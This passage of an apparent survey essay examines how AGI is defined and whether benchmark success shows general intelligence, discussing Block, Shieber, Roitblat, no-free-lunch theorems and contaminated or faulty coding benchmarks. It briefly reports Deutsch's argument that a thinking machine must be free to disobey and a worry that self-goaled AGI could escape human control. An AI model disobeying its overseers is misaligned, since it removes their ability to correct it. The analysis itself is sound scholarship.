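- **Dividing a given goal into steps.** Her manager tells her to reduce late arrivals on one route by a tenth. She plans to collect the timings, find the slow sections and redraw the timetable.
- **Framing a vague problem.** Her manager says only that passengers are unhappy. She works out what they are unhappy about, which part of it the company can change and how she could tell whether a change had worked.
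- **Choosing a problem.** Nobody has complained, but she notices that no bus reaches the hospital before the morning shift. She decides that this deserves her time more than the timetable does.
- **Having ends of her own.** She cares whether people can get to the hospital, and would go on caring if the company told her to stop.

A system could have some of these abilities without the others. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that starts work when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to work without it. They have done some framing, since no one had told them how to define a finished car without that part. But they didn't choose to make cars, and Calderonio argues that they didn't really decide anything.

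Definitions of AGI that discuss goals differ in the abilities they require. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) offers a simpler definition, which requires a system to choose the best action toward a goal in any environment and to create sub-goals along the way.

| | Dividing a goal into steps | Framing a vague problem | Choosing a problem | Having ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
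| Rathi | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, and it should not have them |
| Roitblat | Implied | Yes | Yes | Must set goals, but need not want anything |
| Deutsch | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roli and colleagues; Jaeger | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hughes and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

Deutsch's entry in the last column comes from a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), in which he argues that a machine able to think would have to be free to disobey. Simon is not in the table because he was not defining AGI. His model explains how a solver might divide a goal into steps and frame a vague problem, but the architect in his example starts work because a client asked for a house.

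### Whether autonomy belongs in the definition

The main objection to this definition is that choosing ends is a matter of autonomy, which is separate from intelligence. A doctoral student who accepts the problem her supervisor suggests is no less intelligent than one who insists on finding his own. By Jaeger's account, a bacterium has ends of its own, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Having ends therefore isn't enough for general intelligence, and it's not obvious why it should be necessary.

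Several other definitions separate generality from agency. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, and Legg and Hutter fix the agent's goal in advance. Of the five definitions Calderonio collects, only the one from Roli and colleagues requires a system to identify its own goals. Calderonio also treats generality and agency as separate properties, although he finds that writers on AGI usually expect both. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* (2025) presents intelligence as a characteristic of agents with goals, but measures it by how efficiently agents achieve those goals.

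In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go furthest in separating intelligence from both goals and the means to act. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain what it observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. If it worked as intended, it could understand more than any human scientist without pursuing any goals. It is only a proposal, so it shows that the separation is coherent in theory but not that a system without goals would be equally capable.

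Safety is another reason people give for leaving the choice of goals out of the definition of AGI. Rathi would not let an AGI change its primary goal, because people would build it to do the tasks they gave it. Even Roli and colleagues say that an AGI with its own goals might be beyond human control, which would defeat the purpose of building a beneficial technology. But this is an argument about what to build, and a machine that chooses its own goals could be too dangerous to build even if it were the only kind that qualified as AGI.

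Defenders of self-directed problem solving can reply that the objection excludes too much, because framing a problem is itself intellectual work. In the checkerboard problem, whoever thinks of counting colors has done nearly all the thinking, and the rest is arithmetic. They can do this without any personal stake in dominoes. If a definition leaves framing out because it sounds like autonomy, a system can qualify while people do the hardest part of its work.

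Choosing a problem is partly intellectual work too. Suppose a charity gives a researcher the goal of preventing as many malaria deaths as possible. She must still decide whether to work on vaccines, mosquito nets or the clinics that run out of medicine. To choose well, she needs to judge how many lives each could save, which are likely to succeed and what other people are already doing, and she can be right or wrong about each of these.

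Bengio's proposal also requires this work. A system that forms theories has to represent what it observes, and it may have to recognize that an old representation no longer works. It could do that without having goals of its own.

Roli and colleagues would object that a system can't frame problems without wanting something. Nothing matters to an algorithm, they say, so it has no basis for treating one thing as more relevant than another. But someone else's goal can also guide attention. A private detective with no interest in his client's marriage can still tell which of a thousand receipts is important if he understands what the client cares about, though understanding that is difficult.

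The most defensible version of this definition therefore requires a system to break goals into steps, frame vague problems and choose problems that serve a broad purpose. People can supply that purpose. A separate scale of autonomy would cover whether the system has purposes of its own and whether it has permission to act.

"Without being told" would then mean that nobody had told the system what the problem was, though somebody might have told it the work's purpose. The line between a purpose and a problem is not sharp. "Prevent deaths from malaria" leaves the system far more to work out than "find out why this clinic runs out of medicine in March", and many instructions fall in between.

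It is also hard to see how to grade such a system. An evaluator could put it in a struggling clinic with access to the records and staff, tell it only to make the clinic better, and compare its work after a year with that of a competent new manager. The system might shorten waiting times, while the manager might persuade elderly patients to come in who would otherwise have stayed at home. Rittel and Webber's account of policy problems suggests that judges could agree on every fact about the clinic and still disagree about which of the two had chosen the better problem.

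## The view that general intelligence is the wrong target

Some researchers reject the search for a definition of AGI. A few think that no intelligence is general, so the term names something that can't exist. Others think the term distorts research and policy. Someone with this second objection could believe that people are generally intelligent and still want AI companies to stop talking about AGI.

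### Whether people are generally intelligent

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that people only seem general to themselves. He called human generality "simply an illusion" on a podcast in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, so we never notice we fail at them. Where we can compare ourselves with something better, as in chess, we do badly. LeCun, Judah Goldfeder and two others argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

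Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes another of LeCun's examples. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cuts them and inserts a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but the brain's wiring for vision relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the picture. LeCun is sure that even a person who had the device from infancy would never see as well as other people.

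He is probably right about the visual cortex. But a scientist with recordings from the scrambled nerve could notice that certain fibers usually carry similar signals, conclude they were once neighbors, and write a program to put the picture back together. So whether people can solve this problem depends on whether we count the tools they make.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches the same conclusion as LeCun for a different reason. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. The mental flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor at long-term planning. This is a good argument that nothing can be the best at everything,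 but most definitions of AGI require only enough of each ability, and many adults plan tolerably well and can still learn a new language.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of generality often cite a mathematical result from the 1990s. David Wolpert proved that if we average over all possible problems and give each the same weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

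*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose a learner must label ten mushrooms as safe or poisonous and has seen the correct labels for eight:

1. There are four ways to label the other two.
2. The ninth mushroom is safe in two of them and poisonous in the other two.
3. Whatever the learner predicts for the ninth mushroom, it is right in exactly half of the possible cases. A learner that has found a perfect rule for the first eight does no better than one that tosses a coin.

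If there are *k* possible labels and a learner has seen the labels of *m* out of *n* items, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) complete labelings fit those labels. For any unseen item, each label appears in *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these labelings, so no label is more common than another.

The proof depends on giving every labeling equal weight, so a world in which similar mushrooms are similarly poisonous counts no more than one in which poison occurs at random. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out the strange result that, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one.

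*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) uses equal weights to show that a method succeeds only to the extent that it suits the problems it is applied to. Wolpert says he never meant to recommend equal weights as a description of the world. In one of his examples, a search for the lowest point in a landscape, a method that always goes downhill does no better over all possible landscapes than one that always goes uphill.

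Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all search methods to perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. If each problem is pictured as a landscape, the set must also contain every version of that landscape made by cutting it into cells and rearranging them. Collections of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition, because their landscapes tend to have slopes that a search can follow downhill, and most rearrangements would break those slopes up.

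Wolpert warns that knowing the world favors some problems over others doesn't make the theorem irrelevant, because it doesn't tell us which method suits the favored problems. Letting a system choose among many methods, as Yampolskiy suggests, doesn't help, because the system's way of choosing is itself a method and the theorem applies to it too.

The missing evidence has to come from real data, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) supplies some. Data with a pattern can be compressed, meaning that a program shorter than the data can reproduce it. Random data almost never can, because the chance of shortening a random string by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Real datasets compress easily, and neural networks tend to fit simple patterns over complex ones. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline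 delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalized well, although the tables had no spatial structure.

The theorem rules out a learner that does better than chance across every conceivable world, but it allows one that does well on most problems in our world. *The Relativity of AGI* is right that any claim of general learning assumes something about which tasks will come up. A definition of AGI can state that assumption, for instance by limiting itself to tasks that people can learn.

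In another version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. This would be a serious problem if a system had to learn every task separately, but someone who has learned fractions can use them in both cooking and carpentry. They accept that related tasks can help each other, but reply that training on many tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them. They are probably right that a specialist like AlphaFold will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's task with the same resources. But a general system that can run AlphaFold doesn't need to be better than it at predicting protein structures.

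### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the brain and today's large AI models come close because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can run any program.

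Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people don't have unlimited time or memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's theoretical point is also too weak to support his conclusion. A cheap laptop with enough added memory can run any program too, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent.

He makes a stronger practical point, that people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues maintain that we can adapt only to the kinds of task that mattered to our ancestors, which makes it hard to explain how anyone designed an airliner. They could answer that we do such things badly compared with what is possible, just as we play chess badly. That may well be true, but designing airliners even badly takes abilities far beyond those of a specialist in gathering food.

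Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun uses it to mean without limits, while Hassabis uses it to mean covering a very wide range. Hassabis's use is closer to ordinary English, since a doctor in general practice doesn't perform brain surgery. They agree more about the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

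### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. They define this as the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. The system wouldn't need to have all these skills at once, and it could consist of many specialized parts. They argue that different AIs should handle protein folding and household chores such as folding laundry.

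The paper argues that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. It rejects Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible and the definition in OpenAI's charter as impossible to assess, because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. It calls Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general. The paper also responds to the objection that this is only semantics. It argues that the words researchers use affect what they try to build, and that belief in human generality has led people to set the narrow goal of imitating humans.

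Although this proposal rejects generality, it is still very broad. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would satisfy many definitions of AGI once it had done the learning. The paper describes its definition as closest to Chollet's, except that it avoids the word "general" and doesn't use people as the yardstick. It also leaves "useful" undefined, a gap much like the one in "economically valuable work". Learning speed alone can mislead because it doesn't account for what Chollet calls priors.

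### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues leave open whether general intelligence exists but argue that pursuing it makes several existing problems in AI research worse. People who use the term "AGI" assume that they have the same goal. Vague goals also lead to weak experiments, because almost any result can count as progress. Researchers treat the choice of goal as technical when it partly concerns what kind of society people want.

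Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another problem "generality debt". A developer who promises a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. An engineer can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but a system that is supposed to work anywhere has no normal operating conditions. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts and its success on data it hasn't seen. A system might become more general in one sense and less general in another.

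They propose that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them, including users and researchers from other disciplines. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and admit that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid some of the problems. But they think AGI appeals to people largely because it offers the whole field one grand aim, and that a careful definition won't remove the hopes and fears already attached to the word.

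The paper makes a good case that these problems exist but a weaker one that the term "AGI" causes them. Companies would compete for benchmark scores whatever they called their goal, and the paper doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. The charge of generality debt is the most convincing, because the promise to do everything is part of what "general" means.

### AGI as a milestone

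Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to treating AGI as an event. They published *AGI is not a milestone* on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, because everyone could tell when the bomb worked and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

They argue that each kind of definition fails to identify a moment of arrival:

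- **Effects on the world.** Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the system can settle the matter.
- **Internal workings.** Nobody has a reliable way to observe whether a system understands or reasons as people do.
- **Behavior in tests.** Developers can train a system to pass a benchmark without making it useful elsewhere.

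Even a very capable system would take decades to change the economy, they think, because firms must first build products, retrain staff and reorganize their work. Electricity and computers spread this way. They also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far people let it affect the world. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they say, no business or government would have a reason to do anything differently. (A contract that mentioned AGI, as OpenAI's with Microsoft did, would be an exception.)

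The argument about timing assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. That is a reasonable starting point, but a capable AI system might help a firm reorganize itself, which electricity couldn't do. The distinction between capability and power is also less secure than they suggest. A model that can turn software flaws into working attacks, as Astra can, might gain access that nobody meant to give it. They concede that self-improving AI systems could cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of that. But they argue that "AGI" is the wrong name for what to watch, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting the definition.

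### Why evidence alone can't settle the question

In 2023 Microsoft researchers said that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. He explains this with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term that both describes a thing and judges it. "Art" is a common example, because two people can agree about every brushstroke in a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

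"Intelligence" works similarly, since calling something intelligent is partly saying that it has abilities worth having. Aguilera Briones claims only that more evidence about AI systems won't necessarily end the argument, not that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) also compares AGI to Rittel and Webber's wicked problems, whose solutions are better or worse, not true or false.

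People's values affect which definition they choose more than how they apply it. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's values. People draw on their values when they decide whether a system without that kind of memory should count as AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore wants those making the decision to say openly who set the standard and who profits from the answer.

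### Keeping the word or replacing it

Defenders of the term can accept much of this, because "AGI" may still be a useful name for a real and important change even if it is not a milestone. The Industrial Revolution has no exact start date, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that growth during it averaged less than 3% a year, yet it transformed how people lived. Hassabis expects AGI to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder. If he is even roughly right, people need some way to talk about it beforehand.

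Vagueness causes more trouble for the term "AGI" than for "Industrial Revolution". Historians named the Industrial Revolution after seeing its effects, whereas people use "AGI" to make forecasts and to announce that it has arrived. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini program, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he now thinks they still cannot learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

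Several replacements for "general intelligence" are more precise. LeCun would instead speak of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but someone must still decide which of a cat's abilities matter. Ability profiles, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores, show strengths and weaknesses without giving a single verdict. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" and defines it with a list that includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Kapoor and Narayanan object that his list also includes things people would have to permit, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

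Named capability thresholds go further by attaching a consequence to a specific ability. Some companies use such safety levels to decide whether they can release a model. For example, a company might have to restrict who can use a model if it can break into well-defended computer networks without help. Testers can check for that ability without agreeing on what intelligence is. But someone has to think of the dangerous ability in advance, and a company that sets its own thresholds can change them.

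## Whether success on tasks shows general intelligence

A tester can find out whether a model can break into a particular network by letting it try. General intelligence is harder to observe because it is supposed to extend to tasks the system hasn't been tested on. Even researchers who judge a system only by what it can do, such as Morris and colleagues, must infer from a limited set of results how it would perform on everything else. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could answer every possible question sensibly and still have no intelligence.

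### Block's conversation machine

Block was attacking definitions of intelligence based on the Turing test. One problem with that test is that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence about her father, the program asked what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

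Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, therefore considers a stricter definition that doesn't depend on a judge. It says that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then describes a machine that meets this definition for conversations of up to an hour:

1. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
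2. The team keeps the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
4. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that match everything so far, and repeats the process.

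Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who appears brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Block's argument allows a machine to be intelligent without thinking the way people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only some ways of producing intelligent behavior, including looking up replies. He admits he can say little about what intelligence does require, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

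Block does not think that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If designers gave a machine general methods for learning, what it worked out with them would be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence is her own despite her parents' efforts. Roitblat is stricter, since he counts the network's design and the training data as human contributions to what a system achieves. Language models are hard to classify under Block's distinction because they learn from an enormous number of human replies but also produce sentences that nobody wrote.

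Some philosophers reject Block's view that the machine isn't intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that a machine that processes information and behaves this well might deserve credit for some intelligence, however inefficient it is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows this.

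### Why nobody could build it

The machine would need an impossible amount of storage. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a single imaginary counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

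Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point but argues that a short conversation could still expose any memorizing machine that anyone could build in this universe. He deliberately overestimates how much information the universe can hold, at 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more possible conversations than the universe could store. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a conversation of that length takes less than a minute.

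Calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduce the limit to about 27 seconds, because only storage close enough to respond in time is useful in a conversation. If the memory filled the universe, a signal would take billions of years to bring back a reply from the far side.

The tester can sample from all those conversations instead of trying every one. In one of Shieber's examples, a system has a general capacity if it could reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The tester picks *k* conversations at random, and the system passes if it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a system without the capacity will pass is less than e^(−*k*/16). This upper limit is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and less than one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

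This works only if the tester chooses the conversations at random and keeps the choices secret. A system that knew the 100 conversations in advance would need to store only those 100. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to subjects the program handles well, so the transcript looks impressive to people who don't know how the questions were chosen.

His argument rules out pure memorization, but not every unintelligent method. Block had already suggested a hybrid that combined a smaller store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Memorization is also much easier on a benchmark than in open conversation, because a benchmark might have only 500 questions, and a memory stick can hold all the answers.

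### Affirming the consequent

Roitblat takes up Block's argument and applies it to benchmarks. He says that people who infer general intelligence from a high score commit a fallacy called affirming the consequent:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. It passed the test.
3. Therefore it has general intelligence.

A system's success on tasks doesn't prove that it has general intelligence, because something else could have produced that success. Roitblat compares the inference to seeing an empty cookie jar and concluding that a particular person took the cookies.

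Roitblat gives the example of Winogrande, a benchmark meant to test common sense. It grew out of an earlier test with pairs of sentences such as "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared [or advocated] violence." A reader uses common sense to decide who "they" are in each version. But a program might get both right because "feared" tends to appear near words like "councilmen" and "advocated" near words like "demonstrators". Roitblat counts ten models that score above 85% by various methods, and one can't tell from the scores which method any of them used.

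He also suggests a way to pass the original ARC-AGI without reasoning. A computer would generate every grid pattern that fits the benchmark's rules, and people would label each one with the transformation it illustrates. The model would then only have to report their labels. This plan has the same problem as Block's machine, because a 30-by-30 grid in ten colors has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible patterns. But a smaller version is realistic, since a developer can train a model on similar puzzles and hope they cover most of the test's rules.

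A person can do the hard part of a problem before the test begins, as happened with the Bongard puzzles, which ask the solver to say what distinguishes two groups of six drawings. Kharagorgiev reduced this open-ended question to a choice between two drawings, which a system could get right half the time by guessing. According to Roitblat, Kharagorgiev was candid about the change and claimed only that standard methods were useful for the puzzles "in simplified classification form". His network's score is therefore not a score on the original puzzles.

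Roitblat objects to using a benchmark score as evidence of an ability wider than the task tested. He has no objection to benchmarks when that task is the goal. A hospital that wants a program to find tumors on X-rays should test it on X-rays, and doesn't need to care whether the program sees them as a radiologist does.

### Success as evidence

Roitblat is right that success on a test doesn't prove general intelligence, but it can be strong evidence. The same objection applies to most of what we learn from experience. A doctor who sees a rash that looks like measles can't deduce that the child has measles, because other illnesses cause rashes, but she can be fairly confident if few of them cause a rash like this one. Similarly, how strongly a test result supports general intelligence depends on how often systems without it would also pass.

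An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general and 900 are specialized. General systems pass a test 90% of the time. Specialized systems pass 60% of the time if the test has leaked into the training data, but only 5% of the time if the tasks are fresh.

| | All systems | Pass the leaked test | Pass the fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | 90 | 90 |
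| Specialized | 900 | 540 | 45 |
| **Share that are general** | **10%** | **14%** | **67%** |

Passing the leaked test raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 14%, while passing the fresh one raises it to about 67%. The general systems do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the specialized systems, which pass the leaked test more often.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. For the leaked test the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. For the fresh test the ratio is 90 to 5, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

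Passing a second fresh test would raise the probability to about 97% if that test were independent of the first, but two tests of the same kind rarely are. A specialized system that passed the first because its developer had trained it on similar puzzles will probably pass the second too. If it does so 80% of the time, the second pass raises the probability only from 67% to 69%. Ten benchmarks made of the same kind of question may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

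The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that the system is general should put the chance at a little under 2% after it passes the first fresh test. This explains some of the disagreement over impressive results. Roitblat considers it an extraordinary claim that current models have general intelligence, given what we know about how people build and train them, so he asks for extraordinary evidence. The same result could reasonably convince someone who starts at even odds.

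### Leaks and faulty tests

Nobody knows the pass rates, but researchers can look for reasons why a benchmark might be misleading. An early case was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of them, but Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to the dataset while developing o3. That access may have helped, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the answers.

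The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which companies used to compare their models' programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

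OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a good model had trouble with, and faulty tests can cause such trouble. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

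Most of the faults caused the tests to reject correct work. In 49 tasks the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test loaded a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the problem but gave its function another name would fail. In another 26 tasks the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

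If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score was already close to that limit. This suggests that some models were better at programming than their scores indicated.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns per task to draw out any details they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the description. Prior exposure tends to raise scores, whereas the faulty tests tend to lower them.

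The two problems also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. A model could pass by remembering the project's release notes, but a capable programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed.

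OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score, so we can't subtract the effect. Remembering some fixes doesn't show that a model can't write new ones. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in programming ability, and stopped reporting scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that the company may have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. This possible motive is a reason to want outside audits, but the examples of memorized fixes include one from OpenAI's own model.

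OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

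Some of these faults made the benchmark too easy. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The top score of 80.3% is consistent with this. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether because the tests were lax or because it guessed or remembered what they required.

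Faulty tests also make failure less informative. In the invented example, a system that fails the fresh test has only about a 1% chance of being general, down from 10% before the test. But if faults cut the general systems' pass rate from 90% to 50% and leave the specialized systems' rate at 5%, that chance is about 6%.

### Altered tests and internal mechanisms

Researchers can learn more about a system's method by changing a test slightly and seeing how the score changes. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems into templates, so that they could replace the names and numbers. Scores fell when they changed only the numbers, which should make little difference to anyone who understands the method. They also added irrelevant remarks to the problems, which reduced scores by up to 65%. In a problem about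 counting kiwis, for instance, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five.

These results suggest that the models were partly matching familiar patterns. But the decline varied a lot between models, and irrelevant details also mislead tired or hurried people. The models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence for the value of altered tests than for the abilities of systems in late 2026.

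Changing a test's format can also show that a model's failure was misleading. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, told Science News that earlier language models could solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI quite accurately if someone described the grids in words. Their poor scores on the usual version may have come more from difficulty reading the grids than from difficulty reasoning about them.

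Researchers can also look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. They checked this by replacing the representation of Texas with one of California, and the model answered Sacramento. A model that had memorized the answer to the whole question would not have responded that way.

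To add 36 and 59, the model used one part to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, partly by recalling that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. That recall works as a small lookup table, which resembles Block's machine. Yet the model used the same component in quite different settings, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Because a narrow component can be useful for many tasks, "general" and "task-specific" are better understood as two ends of a scale.

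When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's own account of its method is therefore unreliable evidence. Written reasoning can still expose a leak, as it did with `edit_only`, because the model could not have mentioned that detail unless it had learned it somewhere.

This kind of work is slow, and the Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has traced how a leading model completes a job that takes hours. The studies show that some models combine general steps with memorized facts, but they don't measure how much each contributes to a given benchmark score.

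The correlations Krakauer found between benchmark scores can't settle whether success on tasks shows general intelligence, because either a shared general mechanism or shared training text could produce them.

### A test that would separate the two

The most informative tests are those that a general system and a specialized one would answer differently. A variant of the mutilated checkerboard puzzle is one example. In the famous version, two opposite corners are cut off, and 31 dominoes can't cover what is left, because each domino covers one square of each color and the missing corners have the same color. If the two top corners are cut off instead, the missing squares have different colors and the dominoes fit: three along the top row and four in each of the seven rows below. A system that recognizes the puzzle and recites the famous answer will get this version wrong, while one that understands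 the coloring argument will see that it no longer rules out a covering and will look for one.

A good test would contain many pairs of related problems. In some pairs, the wording would differ but the solution would be the same, so a system that relied on familiar phrasing would make mistakes. In others, the problems would look the same but need different solutions. Testers would write the tasks after the system's training had ended, keep them secret and draw them at random from many fields. Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are private, but developers know the format and can practice on similar games.

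Capable people should attempt the same tasks before a machine does, so that testers can fix the test if its scoring rejects experts' correct answers. Hernández-Orallo and others also want developers to publish results for each question, because an average can hide the fact that a system solves every familiar problem and none of the altered ones.

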